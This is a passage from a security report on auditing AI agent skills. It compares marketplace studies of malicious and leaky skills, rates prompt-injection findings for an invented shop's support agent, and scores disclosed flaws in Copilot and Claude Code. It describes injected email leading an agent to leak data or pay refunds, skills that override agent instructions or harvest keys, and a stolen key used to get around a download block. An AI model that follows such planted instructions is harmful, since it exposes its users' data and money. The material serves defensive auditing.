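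Skills with scripts were more likely to have a weakness, at 40.6% compared with 24.2% for skills without them. Liu and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 2.12. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio divides the odds with scripts (about 0.68) by the odds without (about 0.32). Their abstract describes skills with scripts as "2.12× more likely" to contain a weakness, but the ratio of the two rates is only about 1.7. Part of the gap could also come from the scanner, since there is more code to match when a skill includes a script.

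Auditing only the skills with scripts, which make up just 11.5% of the collection, would miss about four fifths of all flagged skills, judging by the rates.

The study also found weaknesses in 44.5% of skills over 500 lines and 27.3% of shorter ones. It presents these as rates for the full collection, but they can't be, because both are above the overall rate of 26.1%. They probably come from a sample with a higher share of weak skills, so longer skills may still be more likely to have weaknesses, even though the rates don't apply to public skills in general.

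Snyk (2026) found a higher overall rate in its ToxicSkills audit, published on 5 February. It scanned 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and reports that 36.8% had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The table compares ClawHub with the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and with the confirmed malicious skills.

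| Snyk's category | ClawHub | Top 100 on skills.sh | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious download | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe credential handling | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Secrets in the skill | 10.9% | 2% | 32% |
| Third-party content | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Unverifiable dependencies | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
| Direct access to money | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |

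The headline of Snyk's post reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but neither figure matches the table. The 1,467 are skills with a flaw of any kind, 36.8% of those scanned, and the prompt injection rate on ClawHub was 2.6%. The post's 10.9% rate for secrets is also in doubt. In their account of the same scan, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give 0.7% and count 34 ClawHub skills with hardcoded secrets. The post also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so its figure for secrets may be a copying error.

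Snyk says its critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills. Both results are biased in the scanner's favor. Snyk's reviewers confirmed malicious skills from among those the scanner had flagged, so the detection rate excludes any attack the scanner missed entirely. Snyk had also tuned the detectors to avoid false alarms on popular legitimate skills.

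The most common category, third-party content, covers skills that fetch text a stranger could have written. Snyk acknowledges that many skills do this by design, so even a well-written skill can get this finding.

### Leaked credentials

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied one kind of harm, leaked credentials, in more depth. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and used static checks to narrow them to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake keys, three times on ordinary input and three times on content containing hostile instructions. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that showed something suspicious.

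They classed 907 of these as benign because the skill had declared its use of the credential and needed it to work. A weather skill, for instance, has to send the weather service its key. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had a real leak. The researchers attribute 437 of them to negligence and 83 to malice.

Debug messages were the main cause, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the negligent skills (73.5%), or 59% of all 1,708 issues when malicious skills are included. While writing a script, a developer may add a line that prints a login token to the screen and then forget to remove it. In an ordinary program, that output usually stays on the developer's screen. With an agent, the surrounding program captures the output and puts it into the context window, so an attacker who can question the agent may be able to get the token. A Google Workspace skill in the study leaked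 its login tokens this way.

Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their files. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI coding assistants in the development history of 72% of these. They don't say how common such signs are among skills without leaks, so this is weak evidence that the assistants caused the leaks.

In 76.3% of the affected skills, the leak came from the combination of the written instructions and the code, so an auditor who read only one of them would miss it. For instance, the instructions might tell the agent to ask the user for a key and pass it to a function that quietly forwards it somewhere else.

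Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, but their test counts suggest that they define "normal" broadly. Only 283 skills leaked in at least two of the three runs on ordinary input. The other 237 leaked in at most one of those runs, and leaked at least once when the researchers planted hostile instructions in content the skill read. Many developers of these 237 skills may have made no mistake beyond letting the agent read outside text while it held a key.

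After the researchers reported the leaks, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the files, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. A leaked key therefore remains an unresolved finding until its owner cancels it, even if the owner has deleted it from the file.

### What malicious skills look like

Liu, Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on skills that attack their own users. They confirmed 157 such skills among the 98,380 in their snapshot, or 0.16%. These skills contained four weaknesses on average, and 80% had three or more. A single suspicious line could be an honest mistake, but that is less likely when a skill has a script that collects keys, code that sends them to a third party and an instruction not to mention it.

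Of the 632 weaknesses in these skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in scripts. The three most common types were downloading and running outside code, manipulating the agent's behaviour, and collecting credentials. The researchers found that 115 of the skills had functions a user could not have guessed from the description.

The names of malicious skills did not reveal what they did. A skill called "math-calculator" opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine. One called "email" sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. The size of SKILL.md also had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses.

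The researchers distinguish two strategies: downloading and running outside code, and overriding the agent's instructions. In 110 skills, the attacker used only the first, usually to steal data. In 16, the attacker used only the second, apparently to control the agent. Eight skills used both and the remaining 23 used neither. A scanner that handles only code or only prose will therefore detect one strategy much better than the other.

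These traits may not be typical of future attacks. One actor published 54.1% of the confirmed skills, using a template to imitate well-known brands, so most of the percentages depend on that actor's method.

The count of 157 is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were malicious. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 malicious skills missing from the count. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that never fired during the one-minute test. If even a small share of those triggers are harmful, the true number is much higher.

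(Readers who compare the two studies' tables should go by the names of the patterns. Both use short codes, but SC1 stands for unpinned dependencies in the SkillScan study and for command injection in the follow-up.)

### Why the counts disagree

Depending on the study, the share of bad skills runs from 0.16% to 36.8%:

| Study | Source and date | Skills | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
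| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | Any of 14 patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 0.16% |
| Snyk | Mainly ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | Any flaw | 36.8% |
| | | | Critical flaw | 13.4% |
| | | | Confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | 17,022 | Any credential leak | 3.1% |
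| | | | Malicious credential leak | 0.5% |

The rates differ mostly because the studies count different things. The 26.1% includes skills whose only problem is an unpinned package, while the 0.16% includes only skills that behaved suspiciously in a sandbox and that two reviewers then judged malicious. Snyk's 36.8% includes skills that merely read web pages or handle money.

The rate of malicious skills a study finds also depends on where the skills come from. Snyk's confirmed rate is about 12 times that of Liu, Chen and colleagues. ClawHub let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish a skill, and attackers were running campaigns there at the time, while skills.rest and SkillsMP mostly index code already on GitHub. The studies also treat copies and deleted skills differently. Liu and colleagues merged identical skills and dropped 7,353 whose files had disappeared, which may have removed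 malware that someone had already caught. Snyk worked from a historical copy of ClawHub and counted a malicious skill again if it reappeared under a new name.

All these figures go out of date quickly. Crawls of SkillsMP found 15,082 skills in December, 73,193 in January and 170,226 on 12 February, though the last figure includes skills no longer on offer. The ClawHub marketplace began screening published skills after the reports of February 2026, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there between February and May that the screening had not blocked. Snyk's percentages describe ClawHub before the screening, so they are a poor estimate of its current state.

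The detectors differ enough to change the results even for one marketplace. Chen and colleagues looked only for credential leaks, yet they found malicious skills at three times the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues also sampled only SkillsMP, a month later, and ran each skill in the sandbox for two minutes instead of one. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the studies don't show which one does.

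Some counts may be impossible to reconcile. OWASP attributes 1,184 malicious skills to a single ClawHub campaign in January 2026. That would be about 30% of the skills Snyk collected in early February, of which Snyk confirmed 76 as malicious. These percentages aren't reliable estimates of the chance that a particular skill is dangerous, but they can help the owner of an agent decide what to look for.

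### OWASP's ten skill risks

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* is the list that practitioners are most likely to meet. Its entries don't correspond one to one with the nine kinds of finding:

| OWASP risk | What it covers | Nearest kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious skills | Skills that someone built to do harm | Hidden instructions, among others |
| 2. Supply chain compromise | Attacks through registries, authors' accounts, packages and settings files | Unpinned dependencies |
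| 3. Over-privileged skills | Access beyond the skill's purpose | Excess permission, open outbound channels |
| 4. Insecure metadata | Misleading names, descriptions or declared permissions | Hidden instructions, in part |
| 5. Unsafe deserialization | Skill files that run code as the agent loads them | None |
| 6. Weak isolation | Skills that run with the agent's full access to the machine | Excess permission |
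| 7. Update drift | Missed repairs and unchecked updates | Unpinned dependencies, instructions fetched at run time |
| 8. Poor scanning | Scanners that miss attacks in prose | None |
| 9. No governance | No inventory, approval process or audit trail | Missing logs |
| 10. Cross-platform reuse | Security settings that disappear when a skill moves to another product | None |

Several of these risks lie outside the skill. Unsafe deserialization is mainly a fault in the program that loads the skill. Some loaders read a skill's header in a way that lets the header run a command before the user has asked for anything. Poor scanning and missing governance are failures of the organisation, so an auditor can find them by examining the whole company but not by examining one skill's files.

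OWASP's list has no separate entries for prompt injection or secrets. OWASP treats prompt injection as a method of attack that appears under several risks, including malicious and over-privileged skills. This suits a list about managing skills, but it leaves an auditor with no obvious category for the shop's first finding, that customer mail mixes with the refund rules, or for the payment key in the system prompt.

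The categories also overlap. OWASP cites the deletion of Summer Yue's mail under both excess permission and missing governance, and an unpinned package fits both supply chain compromise and update drift, so two auditors could file the same weakness under different categories. Some of the supporting evidence also needs checking. OWASP says Snyk confirmed that all malicious skills combined hostile code with hostile prose, but Snyk's own figure is 91%.

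An auditor can still add the OWASP number to a finding as a second label, which helps an owner who reports against that list. The main label should describe what is wrong in the agent itself, so that a developer knows what to change. For example, "the mail tool sends to any address" is more useful to a developer than "over-privileged skill".

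## Severity tiers and the rules that assign them

A severity tier is a label, such as Critical, High, Medium or Low, for how bad a finding is. Auditors use similar labels but assign them by different rules. Some rate what an attacker could achieve, while others give every match of a known pattern a preset tier or use the rating of the general class of risk. The same weakness can therefore be High in one audit and Low in another without either auditor having made a mistake, so an owner needs to know which rule produced the rating.

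### Rules based on consequences

Microsoft publishes the classification that its security response centre uses to sort reports about its AI systems. Its tiers are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. For prompt injection, the tier depends on what the attacker gains and on whether the victim has to do anything:

- **Critical:** the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the user does nothing (a "zero-click" attack).
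- **Important:** the attacker can do the same things, but only if the user clicks or otherwise takes part.

An attacker who can only change what the model writes reaches neither tier. If an email makes a support agent answer in pirate slang, the reply embarrasses the shop, but nobody loses data or money. Microsoft gives reports of harmful content, such as hate speech, no severity rating and decides only whether they are in scope.

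In the invented shop, the agent reads customer email as it arrives, so an email that makes the agent send out someone else's order is a zero-click attack and is rated Critical. If the agent ran only when an employee pressed a "draft reply" button, the same email would be rated Important. The practical difference could be small, because an employee would press the button for every email, including hostile ones.

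Microsoft rates some other attacks by the sensitivity of the information they expose. A weakness that lets an attacker reconstruct training data is Important if the data is confidential and Low if it is public. One that lets an attacker copy a model with confidential weights is Critical. These tiers apply only when the attacker can be reasonably confident of the result, so a lucky guess at a customer's address wouldn't count.

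Microsoft does not treat extraction of the system prompt as a vulnerability, so under its classification there is nothing to report if the prompt holds only refund rules and a greeting. But if the prompt contains a working payment key, the auditor should report the key, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

A rule that assigns tiers by consequence still leaves room for judgement. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to repeat another customer's last message, and it does. Microsoft rates extracting other users' inputs as Important when the inputs are confidential. But the same incident is Critical if the auditor regards the request as prompt injection, because the customer took another user's data without any action by that user. Microsoft describes its tables as guidelines and also considers how easy a weakness is to exploit, so a report's final tier may differ from the one in the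 table.

### Rules based on patterns

Working out a finding's consequences takes time and information about the whole agent. A scanner that checks thousands of skills has neither, so its developers usually assign each pattern a severity in advance.

Liu and colleagues assigned a severity tier to each of the 14 patterns in SkillScan. Two researchers did so independently, before they had seen any skills, and initially disagreed about only one pattern, the search for sensitive files.

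| Tier | Patterns | What the tier is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| High | Instruction override, hidden instructions, exfiltration commands, environment variable harvesting, context leakage, credential access, external script fetching, obfuscated code | Likely malice, or a weakness that attackers can exploit immediately |
| Medium | Behaviour manipulation, external transmission, file system enumeration, sudo or root execution | Either an attack or negligence |
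| Low | Excessive permissions, unpinned dependencies | Poor security habits |

A skill receives the highest tier among the patterns it matches. Nobody judges severity during the scan, so skills with the same matches always get the same tier.

The tiers combine the author's likely intent and the possible harm, though an owner may want to consider them separately. An unpinned dependency is rated Low because authors usually leave out the version through carelessness. But an attacker who takes over the package can do just as much damage as if the author had left it out on purpose.

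Rating a skill only by its most severe pattern also discards information. A skill with one High pattern gets the same rating as a skill with six, and a skill with several Low patterns stays Low even if those patterns are dangerous together.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the list of issues that the scanner mcp-scan can detect, has separate entries for dangerous combinations of tools, called toxic flows. A "data leak" flow needs a tool that reads content a stranger could have written, a tool that reads private data and a tool that can send data out. A "destructive" flow needs only a tool that reads such untrusted content and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. Each tool may be harmless on its own, and one tool may fill several roles. The invented shop has both flows, since its agent reads strangers' mail, looks up orders, sends mail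 and pays refunds.

Most entries on the list are single issues with short codes. Codes that begin with E mark identified threats, which Invariant Labs wants developers to address as soon as possible, and those that begin with W mark warnings about potential threats. The list has no severity tiers, but Snyk uses the same codes in its audits on skills.sh and adds a tier to each one.

Snyk's *audit-skill* (2026) reports on a skill that audits other skills. Snyk rated the skill High overall and found one High issue, W007, for insecure handling of credentials. The skill's report format requires the agent to quote the exact lines that triggered a finding, so if one of those lines contains a password, the report will repeat it. Human auditors can make the same mistake, so they should mask secrets in their evidence. The skill also had three Medium issues: it reads other people's skills from public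 repositories, downloads and runs a package during the audit, and has invisible characters in its files.

Snyk's overall rating seems to follow SkillScan's rule of taking the highest tier, though Snyk's audit pages don't state a rule. Snyk's *agent-security* (2026) lists a Critical issue for malicious code and a Medium issue for attempts to modify system services, and the overall rating is Critical. Snyk's *github-agentic-workflows* (2026) lists Medium issues for third-party content and for a dependency fetched at run time, and the overall rating is Medium. The site labels the skills rated High or Critical "Fail" and the Medium one "Warn".

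The letter at the start of a code doesn't reliably indicate its tier. W007 is a warning, for example, but Snyk rates it High. Most issues also have a risk number of up to 1.00, but the tier doesn't appear to depend on it. Snyk rated W012, the code for dependencies fetched at run time, Medium in two audits, with a risk of 0.70 in one and 1.00 in the other.

Ordinary code scanning has a more systematic way to set such tiers. GitHub's *About code scanning alerts* describes how the engineers behind the scanner CodeQL rate a new security query, which is a rule that searches code for one type of flaw:

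1. They collect the published vulnerabilities of that type.
2. They look up the scores of those vulnerabilities in CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws.
3. They take the 75th percentile, the score that about three quarters of the vulnerabilities do not exceed.
4. Every alert from the query gets that score, which GitHub converts to Critical, High, Medium or Low.

This ties each tier to a record of real cases. It also errs towards caution, because every new alert receives a score at least as severe as most of the past cases. Liu and colleagues could hardly have done the same for skills, which were about two months old when they collected their data. They based their tiers on their own judgement of how an attacker might use each pattern.

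### Ratings for classes of risk

OWASP rates classes of risk, rather than individual findings, in its list of the ten worst risks for skills. In the June 2026 edition, malicious skills and supply chain compromise are Critical. Over-privileged skills, insecure metadata, unsafe deserialization and weak isolation are High, and the other four are Medium.

OWASP's ratings can help a company decide which safeguards to build first, but they don't measure the severity of an individual finding, which can vary enormously within a class. For example, one skill may be able to read a user's whole calendar when it needs only today's appointments, while another may be able to read every password on the machine. Both are over-privileged, and an auditor who copied OWASP's rating would rate both High.

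A class rating is more useful for findings, such as missing logs, that have no attack path from which an auditor could work out the consequence. The auditor can start from OWASP's Medium rating for missing governance and adjust it for the agent being audited.

### One weakness with different tiers

Several weaknesses that appear in more than one scheme have different tiers:

| Weakness | SkillScan | Another scheme |
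|---|---|---|
| Code that the skill downloads and runs | High | Medium (Snyk) |
| Hidden or invisible text | High | Medium (Snyk) |
| More permission than the skill needs | Low | High (OWASP) |
| Unpinned dependency | Low | Critical or Medium (OWASP, depending on the class) |

The first row shows the clearest disagreement. Snyk's *security-scanning* (2026) covers a skill whose automated workflow fetches two code-checking programs from GitHub and runs them. Snyk rated this Medium under W012, but it also fits SkillScan's description of external script fetching, a High pattern, because the workflow downloads the code from a remote address each time it runs.

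Both High and Medium are defensible when a workflow runs code fetched from a remote address. Whoever controls the address can replace the code after the audit, and the new code can do whatever the workflow is allowed to do, which supports High. But many respectable projects fetch programs this way, and the audit found no evidence that these two were hostile, so Medium is also reasonable, at least until something about the source looks suspicious. An owner can decide between the tiers for one agent by finding out who controls the source and what the fetched code could reach.

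SkillScan's pattern covers code that a skill downloads and executes, while W012 also covers instructions. If a skill fetches a page of plain prose and follows it, only W012 clearly applies. Patterns with similar names can differ in this way, so an auditor has to compare the definitions before translating tiers from one scheme to another.

The same caution applies to the second row. Snyk's code W021 flags the presence of invisible characters, while SkillScan's pattern flags hidden instructions. Invisible characters could be left over from copying text out of a word processor, so a lower tier for their presence alone is reasonable.

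SkillScan and OWASP disagree about how severely to rate unneeded permissions, which do no harm until something else goes wrong. SkillScan's Low rating reflects the usual cause, a careless author. OWASP's High rating makes more sense if you expect another weakness to turn up eventually, because the unneeded permission then determines how far the damage spreads. OWASP's view seems more realistic for an agent that reads strangers' mail all day.

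In the dependency row, an unpinned package fits both supply chain compromise, which OWASP rates Critical, and update drift, which it rates Medium. Its rating could therefore differ by two tiers depending on which class the auditor chooses.

### Recording difficulty separately

Some auditors give separate ratings for severity and difficulty. The severity rating describes the harm if an attack works, and the difficulty rating describes what the attacker needs, such as an account, inside knowledge or control of someone else's website. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but assigns a single tier that reflects both.

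With only one label, an owner can't tell a catastrophic attack that requires a stolen password from a moderate one that any customer could carry out. The owner may have time to plan a repair for the first, but someone could try the second today.

Difficulty also differs from user interaction. In the Comet audit by Trail of Bits, the user had to ask for a summary of the attacker's page before the assistant would leak any mail. Under Microsoft's rule, that requirement makes the attack Important instead of Critical. The difficulty is still low, because an attacker who knows the wording needs little more than a few web pages and a user who asks about one of them.

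An injection's difficulty is hard to rate because it may take a skilled person days to find wording that gets past a model's defences, but anyone can then copy it. An auditor who rates an injection "difficult" because it took 200 attempts should give that reason in the finding, so the owner can see that the rating could change as soon as someone publishes the text.

### What bug bounties accept

A company with a bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who report weaknesses. It decides whether to accept a report before rating it, so its acceptance rules show what it counts as a real weakness.

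OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety and abuse problems in March, alongside its existing one for security flaws. It covers third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text can make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent have to show plausible and material harm. The bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own content rules), rude replies, and answers that anyone could find with a search engine.

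A 50% threshold makes sense for a bounty, because the company's staff have to reproduce what a stranger reports, but it would be a bad threshold for an audit. Suppose a hostile email to the invented shop works only 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 emails and reaches 99.4% at 100. An attacker can send 100 emails in a few minutes, so the shop would lose the data to an attack that OpenAI would reject as too unreliable.

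*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated Google bounty for AI products, with one set of rules and reward tables. Google directs concerns about a model's content to each product's feedback function, which records details such as the model version. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope for the bounty.

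Taken literally, that would exclude some of the attacks Google most wants to hear about. Its list of qualifying bugs includes prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, according to heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples, an injected instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Google therefore seems to exclude injections that only affect what the model writes and to accept those that cause a security problem, much as Microsoft does in its top two tiers.

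Google's rewards amount to another severity scale. SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that Google paid up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for a similar attack in a standard product, such as AI Studio. Leaks of sensitive data earned up to $15,000 in either group. Google's maximum reward was therefore higher for changes to a flagship account than for data leaks, whereas Microsoft's rule puts data theft and privileged actions in the same tier. Google's amounts also depend on which product is affected, a factor missing from Microsoft's table for prompt injection.

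Bounty rules are a poor checklist for an audit, since missing logs or an unpinned package wouldn't earn a reward without a demonstrated attack. Both still belong in an audit, because the owner can fix them before anyone finds a way to exploit them.

### Rating the invented shop's findings

The invented shop has changed its agent since the first list of findings. It moved the payment key out of the system prompt and into a payment service that lets the agent issue refunds of up to $20 each without approval, up to a total of $200 a day. The shop also put a key for the order database into the reporting skill to automate its monthly reports. To make the agent more helpful, a developer added a line to the prompt telling it to follow the instructions in customer mail.

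A new audit produces eight findings, numbered F1 to F8. The auditor uses a consequence rule wherever there is a path to a specific harm, and otherwise starts from the tier of a pattern or class. Difficulty is Low if the attacker only needs to send an email, Medium if the attacker first needs a particular file or website, and High if the attacker must take over a widely used software project.

| No. | Finding | Tier | Difficulty | Rule and reason |
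|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Customer mail can make the agent send data to any address | Critical | Low | Consequence: a stranger can get other customers' orders while staff do nothing |
| F2 | Small refunds need no approval | Medium | Low | Consequence: a stranger can take money, but the daily limit caps the loss |
| F3 | The reporting skill fetches instructions from a remote page | High | Medium | Pattern: Medium under Snyk's W012, raised because the agent can also send mail |
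| F4 | An API key for the order database sits in the reporting skill | High | Medium | Consequence: anyone with a copy of the file can read the orders |
| F5 | The order lookup can read every customer's record | High | Low | Consequence: a leak through the agent can expose every customer |
| F6 | The charting package is unpinned | Low | High | Pattern: Low in SkillScan, and no release is known to be hostile |
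| F7 | The prompt tells the agent to follow instructions in customer mail | High | Low | Consequence: an attacker no longer has to trick the model |
| F8 | The agent keeps no record of its tool calls | Medium | Not applicable | Class: Medium in OWASP, and the shop could not trace an attack |

Some of these tiers depend on other findings. F1 is Critical only because F5 lets the attacker obtain other people's orders. If the lookup returned only the orders of the customer who wrote in, the same email would get the attacker little more than his own order history. The shop would still have to verify the customer's identity, because the sender's address on an email is easy to fake. The auditor rates F7 High, although it does no damage by itself, because it turns an attack that might sometimes fail into one that the agent is instructed to carry out.

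F2 is the hardest to rate. An email can persuade the agent to pay an undeserved refund on the shop's authority, without any action by an employee. If the shop counts as the "other user" in Microsoft's rule, the finding is Critical, whether the refund is $20 or $20,000. That is understandable, because Microsoft has products in millions of offices and can't know what a privileged action is worth to each customer. But the shop knows it can lose at most $200 a day, or $6,000 over 30 days, so the auditor lowers F2 to Medium.

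The lower tier depends on the daily limit. If the shop capped only individual refunds, 1,000 successful emails would cost it $20,000. The payment service also has to enforce the limit in code, because a hostile email could persuade the model to ignore a limit written in the prompt.

Someone also has to notice the losses. Without a record of tool calls (F8), the shop could mistake $200 a day for ordinary returns and lose $73,000 in a year. The auditor should therefore record F2 as "Critical by consequence, Medium because of the $200 daily limit". If a manager later raises the limit to speed up refunds, anyone reading the entry will see that the finding needs a new rating.

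## Numerical scores for agent weaknesses

Many security teams already sort ordinary software flaws by CVSS score, so scoring an agent's weaknesses lets them keep both in one queue. However, CVSS was designed for conventional software, and its metrics don't measure what a language model might do with its tools. OWASP therefore built AIVSS, which raises a CVSS score according to the agent's capabilities. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector adds up points on its own scale.

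### What goes into a CVSS base score

In CVSS 4.0, the auditor chooses a value for each of 11 metrics, and a calculator converts those values into a score. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the possible values, and Rapid7 (2023) explains the five metrics that describe the attack.

| Metric | Values | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Where does the attacker have to be? |
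| Attack complexity | Low, High | Does the attacker have to get past a defence? |
| Attack requirements | None, Present | Does the attack depend on particular conditions? |
| Privileges required | None, Low, High | What access does the attacker need beforehand? |
| User interaction | None, Passive, Active | Does anyone besides the attacker have to take part? |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three metrics) | None, Low, High | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability does it lose? |
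| Impact on subsequent systems (three metrics) | None, Low, High | How much do other systems lose? |

Confidentiality is lost when data leaks, integrity when someone changes data without permission, and availability when something stops working.

Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* explains that user interaction is Passive when the attack needs some activity by the user, but nothing a savvy user could spot and avoid. It is Active when the targeted user does something deliberately, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* gives the example of disabling a security feature. In the invented shop, the agent reads mail by itself, so the value is None. A user who asks a browser's assistant to summarise a hostile page is using the product normally, which fits Passive.

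The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) specification, maintained by FIRST, defines the vulnerable system as the one with the flaw. Subsequent systems are anything else affected downstream, a term that also covers human safety. Version 3.1 used a single metric, Scope, to record whether an attack crossed a security boundary. Finite State reports that users disliked Scope and found it hard to judge, so version 4.0 rates impacts on the vulnerable and subsequent systems separately.

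The split matters for agents because the harm often happens outside the agent. If the shop's support agent issues an undeserved refund because of a hostile email, the agent still works normally, but the payment service has paid out the money. An auditor who looks only at the agent's own program would find almost no damage. Auditors still have to decide where the agent ends, though. One may count the order database as part of the agent and another may call it a subsequent system, so their scores can differ even though they agree about the facts.

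A CVSS base score measures severity and should not be the only measure of risk, according to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), a copy of FIRST's guide. The base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and where the system runs, which CVSS covers with optional threat and environmental metrics.

### Three disclosed flaws

Three published flaws show how much a score depends on who chooses the values. Each has a CVE number (the public identifier for a known flaw) and a second set of ratings from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GitHub registered the two flaws in Claude Code and published their vendor-side scores.

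| Flaw | Scored by | CVSS version | Score | User interaction | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot data leak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft | 3.1 | 9.3, Critical | None | Scope changed, confidentiality High, integrity Low |
| | NVD | 3.1 | 7.5, High | None | Scope unchanged, confidentiality High |
| Claude Code key leak (CVE-2026-21852) | GitHub | 4.0 | 5.3, Medium | Passive | All three Low |
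| | NVD | 3.1 | 7.5, High | None | Scope unchanged, confidentiality High |
| Claude Code command execution (CVE-2025-59536) | GitHub | 4.0 | 8.7, High | Passive | All three High |
| | NVD | 3.1 | 8.8, High | Required | Scope unchanged, all three High |

The first flaw, EchoLeak, let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft and NVD agreed on how easy the attack was and that it exposed sensitive data, but disagreed on Scope and integrity. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing only Scope would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2, so Scope accounts for more of the gap.

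The record includes no reasons for either choice. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) explains that NVD analysts work from public information, and the public description of EchoLeak mentions only information disclosure by an attacker. Microsoft knows what else Copilot could reach, which may be why it treated the attack as crossing a boundary.

The same two sets of values recur in other Copilot leaks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one leak at 9.3, with Scope changed and a Low loss of integrity. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists another at 7.5, with Scope unchanged and no loss of integrity. The second page also labels integrity High, but its vector (the string that records each metric's value) has None, and only None fits the score. Microsoft rates both leaks Critical, so a team that sorts by CVSS would treat the second as less urgent than a team that sorts by Microsoft's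 rating would.

In the Claude Code key leak, opening the attacker's code repository loaded a settings file that redirected Claude Code's requests, including the user's API key, to the attacker's server. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), lists GitHub's score of 5.3. GCVE (2026) lists both that score and NVD's 7.5.

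GitHub and NVD disagreed about user interaction in this attack. GitHub rated it Passive, which seems the better choice because the victim has to open the project but sees nothing wrong. NVD rated it None, although for the command execution flaw it counted starting Claude Code in an untrusted folder as user interaction. Doing the same here would have made its score 6.5, a Medium. The score also depends on the CVSS version, since GitHub's values would give 6.3 under version 3.1.

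They also disagreed about the damage. GitHub rated every loss in Claude Code as Low and every impact on subsequent systems as None. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, call the Claude Code flaws critical but give no score. They tested what a thief could do with the key. Anthropic's platform lets team members share files in a workspace, and any member's key gives access to it. The platform blocked downloads of files users had uploaded, but the researchers used the key to ask Claude for a copy of a file, which they could then download. They could also delete files and use up the team's credit.

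The workspace is on Anthropic's servers, separate from the program on the developer's machine, so an auditor could reasonably call it a subsequent system. Rating its losses above None would probably raise the score. In general, an auditor scoring the loss of an agent's credentials should also score the loss of whatever those credentials give access to.

For the command execution flaw, GCVE (2025) lists scores that differ by only 0.1. GitHub and NVD both rated confidentiality, integrity and availability High, and both accounted for user interaction. The 0.1 gap comes from the difference between the two versions. The impact is harder to dispute when code runs on a developer's machine than when an agent leaks data of uncertain value.

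NVD's comments on other flaws registered by GitHub show the same kinds of judgement. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), an analyst lowered one flaw's confidentiality rating from High to Low because the leaked information seemed unimportant. NVD changed the Scope of another because the analyst thought the flaw crossed a security boundary. An audit should therefore include the CVSS version and full vector with every score, so the owner can see which judgement to question.

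### How AIVSS raises a CVSS score

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 of AIVSS to 19 March 2026. Spektion, a security vendor, still gave 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

OWASP explains the idea with a database flaw that scores 8.0 on CVSS. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw is dangerous. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and mail them to a competitor, the same flaw is catastrophic. AIVSS treats the CVSS base score as a starting point and fills part of the remaining distance to 10:

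uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

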